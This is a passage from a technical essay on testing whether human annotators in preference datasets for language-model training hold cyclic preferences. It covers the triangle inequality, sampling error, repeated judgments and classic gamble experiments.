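HelpSteer3-Preference has no triples, so the rule removed no cycles from it. But applying the same rule to the three annotators who judge by kindness, accuracy and brevity would eliminate their cycle. The rule would turn all three pairs into ties if the annotators' preferences were slight, and remove all three pairs if their preferences were stronger.

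Any filter that removes contested pairs has a similar bias. Each consistent annotator can agree with at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle, so when the same people judge all three pairs, at least a third of their votes must go against the majority. Filtering by strength of preference can also break up triples. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested models only on pairs where the annotator found one response "much better", because the "slightly better" judgments were less consistent. This makes the test data cleaner, but a triple with one slight preference loses one of its three comparisons.

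### Six datasets compared

The table applies the audit to six datasets. "No" means that the released judgments could not show that kind of cycle within a single prompt.

| Dataset and source | What each annotator did | Annotators per prompt | Individual cycle? | Pooled cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Ranked four to nine responses | Usually one | No, rankings | No, usually one person |
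| OpenAssistant, Köpf and colleagues | Ranked two or more replies | Several | No, rankings | No, merged ranking |
| PRISM, Kirk and colleagues | Rated up to four responses | One | No, ratings | No, one person |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues | Compared two responses | Three to five | No, one pair | No, one pair |
| Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues | Picked a favorite out of four | Ten or more for 2,582 prompts | No, one choice | No, first choices only |
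| DesignPref, Peng and colleagues | Compared four designs in all six pairs | Twenty | Yes | Yes |

InstructGPT, OpenAssistant and PRISM date from 2022 to 2024 and are now mostly of historical interest. Most InstructGPT comparisons were labeled by only one contractor each because of cost. HelpSteer3-Preference and Community Alignment, both from 2025, had several people judge responses to the same prompt, which makes them much better for studying disagreement. This does not help detect cycles, because neither project asked those people to compare every pair among three responses.

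DesignPref is the exception. Peng and colleagues had two language models generate four designs of a mobile app screen for each of 100 prompts, and twenty professional designers each judged all 600 same-prompt pairs. Each set of four designs contains four triples, which gives 400 triples to check for a pooled cycle and, counting each designer separately, 8,000 to check for an individual one.

The design still has gaps. The dataset has 12,000 judgments, exactly one per designer and pair, with no repeats. Thirteen of the designers later explained their choices on closely contested pairs, but they could see their earlier answers, so their explanations don't work as second judgments. The designers had no neutral option, and about three-quarters of their answers were "better" rather than "much better". Some of those may be arbitrary picks between screens that seemed equally good. With twenty judges,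 votes can split ten to ten, so a search should include cycles of four. The designers were judging the look of app screens, so any cycles might not carry over to written answers about, say, blood-pressure tablets.

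## Testing pooled comparisons against what consistent annotators could produce

Sometimes the only data available for a triple are the pooled shares of annotators who preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. These shares don't show who gave which answers, but one can still check whether consistent annotators could have produced them, because such annotators cannot make all three shares very high at once.

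### The triangle inequality

An annotator who ranks three responses will agree with some of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". The table shows how many for each of the six possible rankings.

| Ranking | Agrees with | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A over B, B over C | 2 |
| B, C, A | B over C, C over A | 2 |
| C, A, B | C over A, A over B | 2 |
| C, B, A | C over A | 1 |
| A, C, B | A over B | 1 |
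| B, A, C | B over C | 1 |

Agreeing with all three statements would be a cycle, and agreeing with none would be the reverse cycle, so every ranking agrees with one or two. Adding this up over a population gives

share(A over B) + share(B over C) + share(C over A) = 1 + share of people who rank the responses A, B, C or B, C, A or C, A, B

The last share lies between 0 and 1, so the sum must lie between 1 and 2. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, present the limits in this form and cite earlier work by Morrison from 1963. Psychologists call them the triangle inequality. The lower limit is equivalent to

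share(A over C) ≤ share(A over B) + share(B over C)

which resembles the rule that one side of a triangle is never longer than the other two combined.

Annotators who have no preference and pick at random stay within the limits on average. Someone who tosses a coin for each of the three pairs adds an expected 1.5 to the sum, which is midway between the limits.

### Three sets of shares

Suppose 60% of annotators agree with each statement. The majorities form a cycle, but the sum is only 1.8, so consistent annotators could have produced the cycle. For example, 80% of them could be divided equally among the first three rankings in the table, and the other 20% equally among the last three.

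If two-thirds agree with each statement, the sum is 2.0, the highest that consistent people can reach. Consistent people produce this result only if a third of them hold each of the first three rankings, as in the example with kindness, accuracy and brevity.

If 80% agree with each of the three statements, the sum is 2.4, and no single population of consistent people answering without error could have produced it. The excess over 2 also gives a minimum for the share of cyclic annotators. A cyclic annotator can agree with all three statements and a consistent one with at most two, so the sum cannot exceed 2 plus the share of cyclic annotators. If everyone judged all three pairs, at least 40% gave circular answers.

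Shares can break the limits even when the majorities form an ordinary ranking. Regenwetter and colleagues give an example about one person's repeated choices that also applies to a population. Suppose 90% prefer A to B, 90% prefer B to C, and 30% prefer C to A. The majorities rank the responses A, B, C, but the three shares sum to 2.1, above the limit of 2. Anyone with consistent preferences who prefers C to A must disagree with at least one of the other two majority preferences. Only 10% disagree with each, so at most 20% can prefer C to A.

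Mistakes can explain a sum above 2. Suppose everyone ranks the responses A, B, C, but annotators answer wrongly 5% of the time on A–B and B–C and 30% of the time on A–C, perhaps because those two responses are long and hard to compare. Then 95% choose A over B, 95% choose B over C and 30% choose C over A, which sums to 2.2. The sum exceeds 2 in this example because the error rate on A–C is higher than the other two rates combined. Errors that were equally common on every pair would pull the sum toward 1.5.

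### Different judges for different pairs

The derivation assumes that one population judged all three pairs. If different people judged different pairs, the sum can be as high as 3 even when every annotator is consistent.

Suppose a developer has 100 annotators for the responses about blood-pressure tablets. Sixty are patients, who all rank the responses A, B, C. Forty are nurses, who all rank them C, B, A. The developer sends the A–B and B–C comparisons to the patients and the C–A comparison to the nurses.

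| Comparison | Who judged it | Share in the data | Share if all 100 had judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | Patients | 100% | 60% |
| B over C | Patients | 100% | 60% |
| C over A | Nurses | 100% | 40% |
| Sum | | 3.0 | 1.6 |

The data contain a unanimous cycle even though every annotator is consistent. The majority preferences of all 100 annotators don't form a cycle, because 60 of them prefer A to both other responses.

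The separation doesn't have to be complete. If patients make up 90% of the judges for the first two pairs and nurses make up 70% for the last, the sum is still 2.5. An imbalance like this could easily happen by accident, for instance if annotators choose their own tasks, or if the developer collects one comparison months after the others from a new group of contractors.

If a population is already near the limit, a much smaller change in who judges a pair can take the sum over it. When a third of the people hold each of the first three rankings, all three shares are two-thirds and the sum is exactly 2. Any change in who judges one pair that raises its share then takes the sum over 2, if the other two shares stay the same.

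Before interpreting a sum above 2, one should therefore find out how the developer assigned pairs to annotators. The limits apply if the same annotators judged all three pairs, or if the developer drew the annotators for each pair at random from the same pool. If the dataset has annotator identifiers, one can recalculate the shares using only annotators who judged all three pairs.

### Sampling error and near-even splits

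When the same people judge all three pairs without error, the limits hold exactly for a group of any size. With random assignment, the limits hold only on average, because the people who judge one pair may differ by chance from those who judge another.

Suppose a developer draws 20 separate annotators for each pair, and 80% of them agree with each statement. If the true shares were two-thirds each, the three observed shares would sum to 2.4 or more by chance about 1.7% of the time, and no other consistent population would produce such a sum more often. With five annotators per pair, a sum that high would occur by chance up to 21% of the time. A sum of 2.4 is therefore fairly strong evidence with 20 annotators per pair but very weak evidence with five.

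Chance can also create a majority cycle without breaking the limits. Suppose that in the whole population 55% prefer A to B, 55% prefer B to C, and 55% prefer A to C, so there is no cycle. Separate random groups of annotators judge each pair. The chance that their majorities form a cycle is

- 21% with 25 annotators per pair
- 13% with 101 per pair
- less than 0.1% with 1,001 per pair.

If the population is split exactly evenly on every pair, each majority is equally likely to go either way, and the chance of a cycle stays at 25% for any odd number of annotators per pair.

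Having the same people judge every pair doesn't always prevent accidental cycles, as the earlier example from Tsetlin and colleagues showed. Regenwetter and colleagues cite this work when they warn that tests based on majorities can have very high false alarm rates in small samples when choices are near 50%. They add that choices may split this evenly simply because people are indifferent or unsure.

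The triangle inequality is less vulnerable to near-even splits, because three shares close to 50% add up to about 1.5. A pooled cycle with majorities of 52%, 54% and 51% gives no reason to suspect individual cycles, and the population may not even have a cycle.

A formal test should compare the shares with all the limits together. Regenwetter and colleagues' companion paper, *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), explains that testing each pair separately increases false alarms. If the observed shares satisfy the limits, no test is needed. If they do not, the best-fitting consistent population lies on the edge of what the limits allow, so the usual chi-square thresholds are wrong. The paper uses a weighted mixture of chi-square distributions instead. Testing many triples also increases false alarms, since 400 tests at the 5% level could produce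 about 20.

### More than three responses

With four or five responses to a prompt, one can apply the limits to every triple of responses, which gives 8 inequalities for four and 20 for five. If they all hold, some mix of rankings of the whole set reproduces every pairwise share.

This guarantee holds only for up to five responses. With six or more, the shares can satisfy the triangle inequality in every triple and still be impossible for consistent annotators to produce. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* cites a count of 910 constraints for six options and 87,472 for seven. Having a computer search directly for a mix of rankings that fits the shares is more practical than checking every constraint. This is not difficult for six responses, which have only 720 possible rankings.

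The test is also stricter with more responses. According to the companion paper, two-thirds of all possible combinations of shares satisfy the limits for three responses, but only 5% do for five. A single triple would therefore usually pass even if its shares were arbitrary.

### A reanalysis of 107 datasets

Regenwetter and colleagues applied the limits to 107 sets of pooled choices from studies published or shared with them between the 1950s and 2010. Researchers had designed many of these studies to produce intransitive choices. The shares fell outside the limits in 12 datasets, and the violation was statistically significant at the 5% level in four of them.

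If all 107 populations had been exactly at the limits, about five would have given a significant result by chance. Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that the four violations are well within the range of false alarms. This is reasonable, but populations comfortably inside the limits would produce fewer false alarms, so some of the four could be real.

Regenwetter and colleagues put little weight on this analysis. Their test assumes that answers are independent, but some studies asked about related pairs one after another, and some let participants go back and change earlier choices. Participants may have made their answers consistent, which would hide cycles. The studies also predate RLHF for language models, so they show what pooled choices often look like in experiments, not how common cycles are among annotators.

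The remaining 95 datasets are consistent with everyone having transitive preferences. They would also be consistent with many people having cyclic ones.

### How cyclic annotators can pass

*Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (Birnbaum, 2020) describes a population in which two-thirds of people have cyclic preferences but the pooled shares look orderly. One third prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Another third have the reverse cycle, and the rest rank the options A, B, C. The opposite cycles cancel out when pooled, so two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer A to C. The majorities therefore rank the options A, B, C, and the shares preferring A to B, B to C and C to A sum to 1.67.

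Pooled shares that do form a cycle are just as ambiguous. All three populations below produce shares of two-thirds for A over B, B over C and C over A.

| Population | People with cyclic preferences |
|---|---|
| One third each rank the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B | None |
| Half have the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A; one sixth each rank the responses C, B, A; A, C, B; and B, A, C | Half |
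| Two-thirds have that cycle; one third have the reverse cycle | All |

The second population passes the test even though its cyclic people all have the same cycle. Each of them adds 3 to the total, but each of the others adds only 1, so the average is 2.

The study that Birnbaum reanalyzed shows this with real choices. Butler and Pogrebna asked 100 people to choose between pairs of gambles, and later asked them the same questions again. In one triple, option A was a certain £10, option B gave a two-thirds chance of £15 and otherwise £3, and option C gave a one-third chance of £27 and otherwise £5. Birnbaum's table lists how many people gave each combination of answers, and the pooled shares can be calculated from it.

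| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 77% | 66% |
| B over C | 85% | 59% |
| C over A | 75% | 50% |
| Sum | 2.37 | 1.75 |
| People who gave all three of these answers | 59 | 39 |
| People who gave the reverse cycle | 0 | 18 |

In the first round, the sum shows that at least 37 of the 100 people gave circular answers, and the actual number was 59. In the second round, 57 people gave circular answers, but 18 of them went the other way round, and the sum fell well within the limits. Someone who saw only the second set of shares would have had no reason to suspect that any answers were circular.

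Birnbaum concludes that researchers should abandon tests based on the triangle inequality. That seems too strong when only pooled data are available, since a clear violation still rules out a single population of consistent, error-free people. But he is right that passing the test is not evidence of consistency. In 2007, Birnbaum and Gutierrez had already recommended looking at each person's combination of answers as well as the overall shares.

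### Why pairwise choices do not identify the annotators

The same cancellation occurs among people who are perfectly consistent. This is why, as noted earlier, pairwise choices cannot identify hidden types of annotator. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* credits this result to Qin and colleagues, but the paper it cites is by Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*.

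Their short proof assumes that each annotator scores responses by weighting features such as relevance and style, then chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose half the population has one set of weights and the other half has exactly the opposite weights. If someone in the first half has an 80% chance of choosing A over B, someone in the second half has a 20% chance. The average is 50%, as it is for every other pair. A population sharply divided over style therefore gives the same shares as one sharply divided over relevance, or one in which everybody tosses a coin.

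The survey's summary of this result differs from the original in two ways. It says that the types cannot be identified "from finite data", but Chidambaram and colleagues prove that even infinitely many annotators would not be enough if each made only one comparison. It also says that rankings are necessary, without mentioning that enough varied pairwise comparisons from the same person can reveal that person's weights. The result is therefore about comparisons that nobody can link to a person. Collecting enough comparisons from each person may still be impractical, because the number needed grows with the number of features.

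Chidambaram and colleagues propose asking each annotator to choose the best of three responses instead of two. They use a theorem from econometrics to show that one such choice from each of infinitely many people identifies the distribution of weights, provided that the responses vary enough in their features and that which responses people see is unrelated to their preferences. The developer who sent different comparisons to patients and nurses violated the second condition.

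In a simulation with two exactly opposite personality types and a third type, three-way choices raised the accuracy of the models trained for the opposite types from 51.5% and 55.0% to 58.4% each. Accuracy for the third type fell from 65.1% to 63.4%. Three-way choices therefore helped modestly in the case where pairwise choices are least informative.

For a single triple, subtraction shows what the extra option adds. The shares of the six rankings sum to 100%, which leaves five unknowns. The pairwise shares provide three numbers, and the shares of first choices provide two more. In the invented group of 100 annotators from earlier, 38 people rank A first and 58 prefer A to B. The 20 who prefer A to B without ranking A first must rank C first, so their ranking is C, A, B. The same subtraction for the other pairs gives the number of people with each of the other rankings.

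Both the theorem and the subtraction assume that everyone is consistent. In the earlier example, half the population has the same cycle. If those people divide their first choices equally among A, B and C, the subtraction assigns a third of the population to each of the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, leaving nobody classified as cyclic. Asking for a favorite out of three can separate types of consistent people, but it cannot show whether people are consistent.

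Even a single pairwise share has several possible explanations. If two-thirds of annotators choose A over B, they may all be torn and choose A two times out of three. Two-thirds may instead always prefer A while the rest always prefer B, or one third may always prefer A while everyone else has no preference and picks at random. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish these cases, however many a developer collects. Asking the same annotators again would show how much of the disagreement is stable, and a "no preference" button would show how many people are picking at random.

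## Testing whether one person's cycle is stable

One set of circular answers doesn't show whether an annotator has a stable cyclic preference or just made a mistake, picked arbitrarily or changed standards between comparisons. Having the same person judge the same pairs repeatedly usually shows which.

### How many cycles slips produce

Suppose an annotator ranks three responses A, B, C, but gives the wrong answer on each pair with probability e, independently of the other pairs. Their answers can form a cycle in two ways:

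- They are wrong only about A and C. The answers are then A over B, B over C and C over A, and the probability of this is e(1 − e)².
- They are right about A and C but wrong about both of the other pairs. This gives the reverse cycle, with probability e²(1 − e).

Adding the two gives

P(cycle) = e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e) × [(1 − e) + e] = e(1 − e)

An error rate of 10% therefore makes 9% of triples cyclic. The formula also gives the earlier figures of 16% at a 20% error rate and 25% for guessing, which is a 50% error rate.

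Nobody can observe e directly, because the annotator's true ranking is unknown, but repeating questions gives an estimate. Two answers to the same pair differ when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability 2e(1 − e). *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) gives the example of a person who reverses 18% of their answers, which implies an error rate of 10%. The expected share of cyclic triples is half the reversal rate, so if an annotator reverses 18% of answers and 9% of their triples are cyclic, slips are enough to explain the cycles.

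This shortcut fails when some pairs are much harder than others. For example, an annotator might be certain that A beats B and that B beats C, but choose at random between A and C. Their average reversal rate over the three pairs is 17%, so the shortcut predicts cycles about 8% of the time, but half of their sets of three answers will be cyclic. Checking each pair separately avoids this error, because it shows that only the A–C answer changes when the annotator sees the questions again.

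Slips also produce one cycle more often than its reverse. With an error rate of 10%, the cycle that takes one mistake is nine times as common as the reverse cycle, which takes two. Regenwetter and colleagues list several studies that treated an excess of a predicted cycle over its reverse as evidence of intransitive preferences, but a person with a transitive ranking who sometimes slips would also produce such an excess.

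### The adviser who changes buildings

Changes of mind can look even more like a cycle than slips do. Regenwetter and colleagues describe a student, Jim, who meets his dissertation adviser three times a week. Each time, he lets her choose between two of three places: the alumni center (A), the business library (B) and a coffee shop (C). After Jim has offered each pair 30 times, his adviser has chosen the alumni center over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni center 20 times. Jim starts to doubt that she is rational.

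She explains that she always picks the place closer to where she has just taught. On Mondays she teaches beside the alumni center, and the places rank A, B, C from nearest to farthest. On Wednesdays she teaches beside the library, and they rank B, C, A. On Fridays she teaches across the street from the coffee shop, and they rank C, A, B. Her ranking is consistent on each day, and each choice in the cycle matches her ranking on two of the three days.

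These three rankings match those of the annotators who judged by kindness, accuracy and brevity, but here the adviser's cycle comes from pooling one person's rankings from different days. An annotator could produce the same kind of cycle by caring most about kindness at the start of a shift, accuracy after rereading the guidelines, and brevity when tired.

Whether the answers formed a cycle depended on when Jim asked the questions. If he had asked about all three pairs on the same day, the answers would never have formed a cycle. If he had asked about each pair once, on a separate, randomly chosen day, they would have formed a cycle a third of the time, which is more often than if she had guessed.

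### Collecting repeated judgments

The following procedure makes it possible to tell these cases apart.

1. **Repeat every pair.** Birnbaum (2013), in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, describes a design in which each question appears twice within a block of, say, 50 questions, and the same person completes many blocks. Differences within a block then indicate slips, and differences between blocks indicate changes of mind.
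2. **Put other items in between.** Otherwise annotators may remember their earlier answers and repeat them. Regenwetter and colleagues kept repeats of a pair at least 24 questions apart, with other kinds of choices in the gap. Written responses are probably easier to recognize than the gambles in that study, so they may need longer gaps. Birnbaum also puts a separate task between blocks, or holds the blocks on different days.
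3. **Switch the sides.** This removes the cycles, mentioned earlier, that come from always clicking on the left.
4. **Keep whole response patterns.** The dataset should record which three answers belong to the same pass, meaning one set of answers to the three pairs. Totals for each pair are not enough.
5. **Allow "no preference".** Regenwetter and colleagues recommend against forced choices for testing transitivity, and suggest letting people say that they are indifferent. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, went a little further. They showed 308 people 15 sets of lotteries five times each and let them decline to choose, at a small expected cost. A cost like this presumably discourages people from declining just to save effort.

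The table shows the expected results for five kinds of annotator when each pair appears twice per block. The two annotators whose rankings change draw them at random from the adviser's three rankings.

| Annotator | Pairs answered differently within a block | Passes that form a cycle | Blocks with the same cycle in both passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranking, 10% slips | 18% | 9% | 0.7% |
| Guesses every time | 50% | 25% | 3% |
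| New ranking for each block, no slips | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| New ranking for each answer, no slips | 44% | 33% | 9% |
| Settled cycle, 10% slips | 18% | 73% | 53% |

The reversal rate alone does not identify a settled cycle, since the first and last annotators have the same rate. The last column distinguishes them best.

Ten blocks of this kind take 60 judgments for a single triple. It takes fewer judgments to collect one pass for every triple and repeat only the triples that come out cyclic. Suppose an annotator judges 1,000 triples, has a settled cycle on 50 of them and an ordinary ranking on the rest, and slips on 10% of judgments. The first pass will find about 122 cycles, of which 36 are settled. About 33 of the 122 will show the same cycle on a second pass, and 27 of those are settled. About 20 will remain after a third pass, nearly all of them settled, but by then slips will have eliminated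 more than half of the original 50. Any estimate of how strong the remaining cycles are should leave out the first pass, because the triples were selected for being cyclic on that pass.

### Four ways to analyze the answers

Weak stochastic transitivity, the oldest of the four common methods, requires that a person who chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, also chooses A over C at least half the time. It is based on the idea that people have one fixed ranking and make mistakes less than half the time, so their most frequent answer to each pair should reveal the ranking. If someone makes mistakes 20% of the time, taking the majority of three answers per pair lowers the share of cyclic triples from 16% to 9%, and taking the majority of nine lowers it to 2%.

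The more often Jim asks his adviser, the more likely her majority choices are to form a cycle, because she chooses each place in the circle over the next two-thirds of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues' main objection to the rule is that someone can violate it while having a transitive ranking at every moment.

Researchers also use a stricter rule, strong stochastic transitivity, under which someone who usually chooses A over B and B over C must choose A over C at least as often as they make either of those choices. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) shows why such rules should not be applied to choices pooled across people. In an experiment on snacks, each person judged all 136 pairs once. The other pooled choices implied that people would choose KitKat over Fruit Snacks more than 83.9% of the time, but they did so only 61.3% of the time. People with different favorites could have produced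 these figures if each picked the snack they preferred with probability 0.87.

Regenwetter and colleagues favor the mixture of rankings, in which a person may have a different ranking each time they answer, but the ranking is always transitive, as the adviser's is. The shares of a person's repeated choices must then satisfy the triangle inequality, just as a population's must. The test has the same weaknesses as it does for a population. A consistent person can fail if their error rates are very uneven, and a cyclic person can pass if they have opposite cycles that cancel out.

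Birnbaum's true-and-error model allows for both slips and changes of mind. Within a block, a person has fixed true preferences, which may be cyclic, and slips at a rate that can differ from pair to pair. Between blocks, the true preferences may change. Suppose the person truly prefers A to B in a share p of the blocks. If each pair appears twice per block, the predictions are

P(A both times) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²

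P(B both times) = (1 − p)(1 − e)² + pe²

P(one of each) = 2e(1 − e)

The third line gives the error rate, and the other two then give p. The same equations work for a group in which each person completes one block, with p as the share of people who prefer A. In one study, 327 people chose twice between a safer and a riskier gamble. Of these, 181 chose the safer gamble both times, 75 chose the riskier one both times, and 71 switched. Birnbaum estimates from this that people made errors 12% of the time and that 72% truly preferred the safer gamble.

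A triple has eight possible true patterns, six rankings and two cycles, and the model estimates how common each is. To test for cycles, one checks whether the model fits much worse when the shares of the two cyclic patterns are set to zero. The method assumes that slips are independent. If the options stayed on the same sides, a habit of clicking on the left would count as a true preference. When a person guesses, e is one half and the data contain no information about p.

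The fourth method, from Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani's *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (2023), uses response times. It relies on the well-established finding that people decide faster when they prefer one option more strongly, so a fast choice of A suggests a strong preference at that moment and a slow one suggests a weak preference. The method identifies a preference for A over B only if, by every cut-off time, the person had chosen A in at least as many trials as B. If someone chose A in 12 of 20 trials but the eight choices of B were the fastest, the result is inconclusive, since eight strong preferences for B could outweigh 12 weak ones for A.

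A cycle counts as genuine if the method finds a preference on every pair in it. Under this rule, the method won't wrongly report a cycle for the adviser, provided that her speed depends on how much closer one place is. On any day, her advantages from choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A add up to zero, because each is a difference between two distances. Their averages over the term also add up to zero, so they cannot all be positive. But if she answered every question equally quickly, the method would wrongly report a cycle. The method may also suit annotation poorly, because annotators spend much of their time reading, and long responses take longer to read however strong the preference.

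The table compares the conclusions that the four methods would reach about three people.

| Method | Fixed ranking with slips | The adviser | One cycle in half the blocks, its reverse in the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | No cycle, given enough repeats | Cycle, wrongly | Misses the cycles |
| Mixture of rankings | No cycle, unless error rates are very uneven | No cycle | Misses the cycles |
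| True-and-error model | No cycle | No cycle, if her ranking lasts for a whole block | Finds both cycles |
| Response times | No cycle | No cycle, if speed tracks strength of preference | Misses the cycles |

### Tversky's gamblers

Most of the laboratory evidence comes from Tversky's 1969 experiment and its replications. Tversky used five gambles in which the chance of winning rose in small steps from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents. He expected some people to ignore small differences in the chance of winning and choose the larger prize, but to choose the safer gamble when the difference was large. Someone who does this will prefer each gamble to the slightly safer one after it, but prefer the safest gamble to the riskiest.

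He first gave 18 students a short pretest and kept the eight whose answers followed this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, those eight judged all ten pairs 20 times each, with other choices mixed in. In one clear example, the first participant chose each gamble over the next safer one 75%, 85%, 80% and 85% of the time, going from the riskiest to the safest, but chose the safest over the riskiest 85% of the time.

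Tversky reported that five of the eight people significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity. In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne found a mistake in his statistical test and concluded that only one did. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, repeated the analysis with more accurate methods and found three. All these counts are of violations of weak stochastic transitivity, which the adviser would also violate. When Regenwetter and colleagues tested the mixture of rankings instead, six of the eight people had shares outside the limits, but only one violation was clearly significant (p = 0.01) and another was borderline (p = 0.05).

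Regenwetter and colleagues object that Tversky picked these eight people for being prone to cycles, so one violation among the original 18 might be a false alarm. The objection is fair if the experiment is used to estimate how common cycles are. But the pretest helps test whether a cycle is stable, because it allowed Tversky to predict whose cycles would recur in new data.

Regenwetter and colleagues then ran their own version with 18 students and no screening. Each student judged every pair 20 times in each of three sets of five gambles: Tversky's gambles at 2007 prices, a set with equal expected winnings, and a set with prizes such as sandwiches and movie rentals. Two of the 54 resulting datasets, both from the same student, significantly violated the mixture of rankings.

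Two violations out of 54 is no more than one would expect from false alarms at the 5% level. One student produced both, which would happen only about 4% of the time if two false alarms fell at random. That student may well have had a real cycle, but the other 17 showed little sign of one.

The experiment also shows that counting cycles is misleading. Twenty passes through ten triples give 200 chances for a cycle, so someone who guessed would produce about 50. The student with the significant violations had 29 cyclic triples in one set and 46 in another. Twelve datasets with no significant violation had more than 29, and the highest count was 55. A settled cycle differs from guessing in that it keeps going in the same direction.

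Birnbaum looked at the order of the answers in the same data and found another possible case, a student whose most frequent answers formed a cycle of four gambles. The complete cycle appeared in 12 of the 20 passes, which would happen at most 0.8% of the time if the student's answers were independent and came from transitive rankings. But with 18 students and five ways to pick four gambles out of five, a result this unusual could easily turn up by chance. Birnbaum says the cycle may or may not be real.

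### Whether one person's answers are independent

The statistical tests in these studies treat a person's 20 answers to a pair like 20 tosses of the same biased coin. Birnbaum argues that real answers don't behave this way. He compared each student's passes with one another in the replication's data. For 15 of the 18 students, passes that were further apart agreed less, which would happen by chance about 0.4% of the time. In other experiments, he and a colleague found people who reversed all 20 of their choices from one block to another. If preferences shift like this, a person's overall shares are averages of several states and can hide cycles that occur within each one.

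Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), a group that includes Regenwetter, defended the replication in *Reply*. They counted how often each student's answer to a pair changed from one presentation to the next. If a student chooses A with a fixed probability θ and the answers are independent, 20 presentations should contain 38θ(1 − θ) changes on average. Of 540 tests, 17 (about 3%) showed a significant departure from this, which is what chance would produce. Cha and colleagues also argued that two tests Birnbaum proposed in 2012 have unknown false alarm rates. They reported that his findings for one set of gambles did not recur when they applied his tests to the same students' answers on the other two sets.

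They also point out that the triangle inequality doesn't require a person's choice probabilities to stay constant. If the person's answers come from a mix of transitive rankings at every point in time, the average choice probabilities also satisfy the inequality. Only the significance test needs independent answers.

Both sides could be right about the data, because their tests measure different things. Cha and colleagues' test examines one pair at a time. If Jim's adviser taught in a randomly chosen building before each pass through the three pairs, her answers to any one pair would be independent and would pass the test, even though her three answers within a pass would always be consistent with one another. The test could also easily miss a slow drift in preferences, because it uses only 20 answers. A comparison of whole passes combines all ten pairs and is more sensitive to drift.

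Birnbaum's 2013 reply gives an example of what repeating a question within a block can show. A person chooses A both times in each of the first eight blocks, and B both times in each of the last 12. Overall, they choose B 60% of the time, so if their answers were independent, the two in each block would differ 48% of the time. The two answers never differ, because the person changed their mind only once, between the eighth and ninth blocks.

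Cha and colleagues objected that a true-and-error model becomes untestable if it lets people change their true preferences between blocks. Birnbaum answers that the model still makes a testable prediction, which is that within a block, people should switch from A to B as often as from B to A. He is right, though preferences that vary in other ways might pass the same test. Neither Tversky nor the 2011 replication repeated pairs within blocks, so this prediction cannot be checked with their data. Anyone collecting new judgments from annotators can avoid the problem by including such repeats.

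### Evidence of settled cycles

In 2011, Birnbaum agreed with his opponents that the evidence against transitivity was weak. For one triple of gambles like Tversky's, he and Gutierrez had estimated that only 1% of people were truly intransitive. In 2020, he reanalyzed Butler and Pogrebna's experiment, in which 100 people judged 11 triples of gambles twice, and got a different result.

Birnbaum found convincing evidence of cycles in three of the 11 triples. In those triples, 26, 12 and 17 people gave the same circular answers both times. If everyone had guessed, fewer than two people per triple would have done so. Under the true-and-error model, which allows for slips, an estimated 51%, 34% and 38% of people had a real cycle. The average over all 11 triples was 18%.

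The highest of these estimates, 51%, is the least reliable. It comes from the triple discussed earlier, whose main cycle was much less common in the second round. The model assumes that everyone keeps the same true preferences in both rounds, and it fits this triple poorly. Between the rounds, participants had to rank the three gambles, which may have led some of them to change their minds. The model fits the other two triples well, so the evidence that some people have cyclic preferences doesn't depend on this estimate.

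Ranyard and colleagues combined the data from Tversky's gambles with four replications, for a total of 116 people. They fitted models in which a person weighs the difference in prizes against the difference in chances for each pair of gambles. Only some weights produce a cycle. For about 35% of the 116, the analysis strongly supported a version of the model that violates weak stochastic transitivity. The total includes 26 people whom two of the studies screened out and whose data are unavailable, so the share is higher among the 90 people analyzed. However, some of those 90 had been selected because they were likely to show cycles.

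For 23% of the 116 people, the best-supported version also violated the triangle inequality, which every mixture of rankings satisfies. This is more informative than a violation of weak stochastic transitivity alone, because the adviser violates that too.

In four of the studies, Ranyard and colleagues or the original researchers also used one set of a person's choices to predict whether another set would violate weak stochastic transitivity. The analysis supported a violation for 20 of the 29 people predicted to show one, but for only 5 of the other 31. Random slips would not carry over from one set of choices to another, so this is good evidence that many of the patterns were stable. The evidence was weakest in the replication by Regenwetter and colleagues, where only two of six predictions were correct.

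Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied their response-time method to two existing datasets, one with 60 people who made 960 choices each and one with 30 people who made 200 choices each in a brain scanner. The method found a preference on every pair for 21% of the possible cycles in the larger dataset and 54% in the smaller one. Of these, 19% and 14% respectively were truly cyclic. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that no model with transitive preferences and noise could explain the cycles, and a later version of the paper, *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (2024), repeats this conclusion.

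The percentages are shares of the possible cycles for which the method gave a conclusive result, not of all possible cycles or of people. In the larger dataset, the method confirmed 19% of the violations of weak stochastic transitivity and left the rest undecided. In the smaller one, it confirmed 40%. The claim about all possible noise depends on the assumption that stronger preferences produce faster answers. The smaller dataset is one of the five that Ranyard and colleagues analyzed, so the two papers' evidence partly overlaps.

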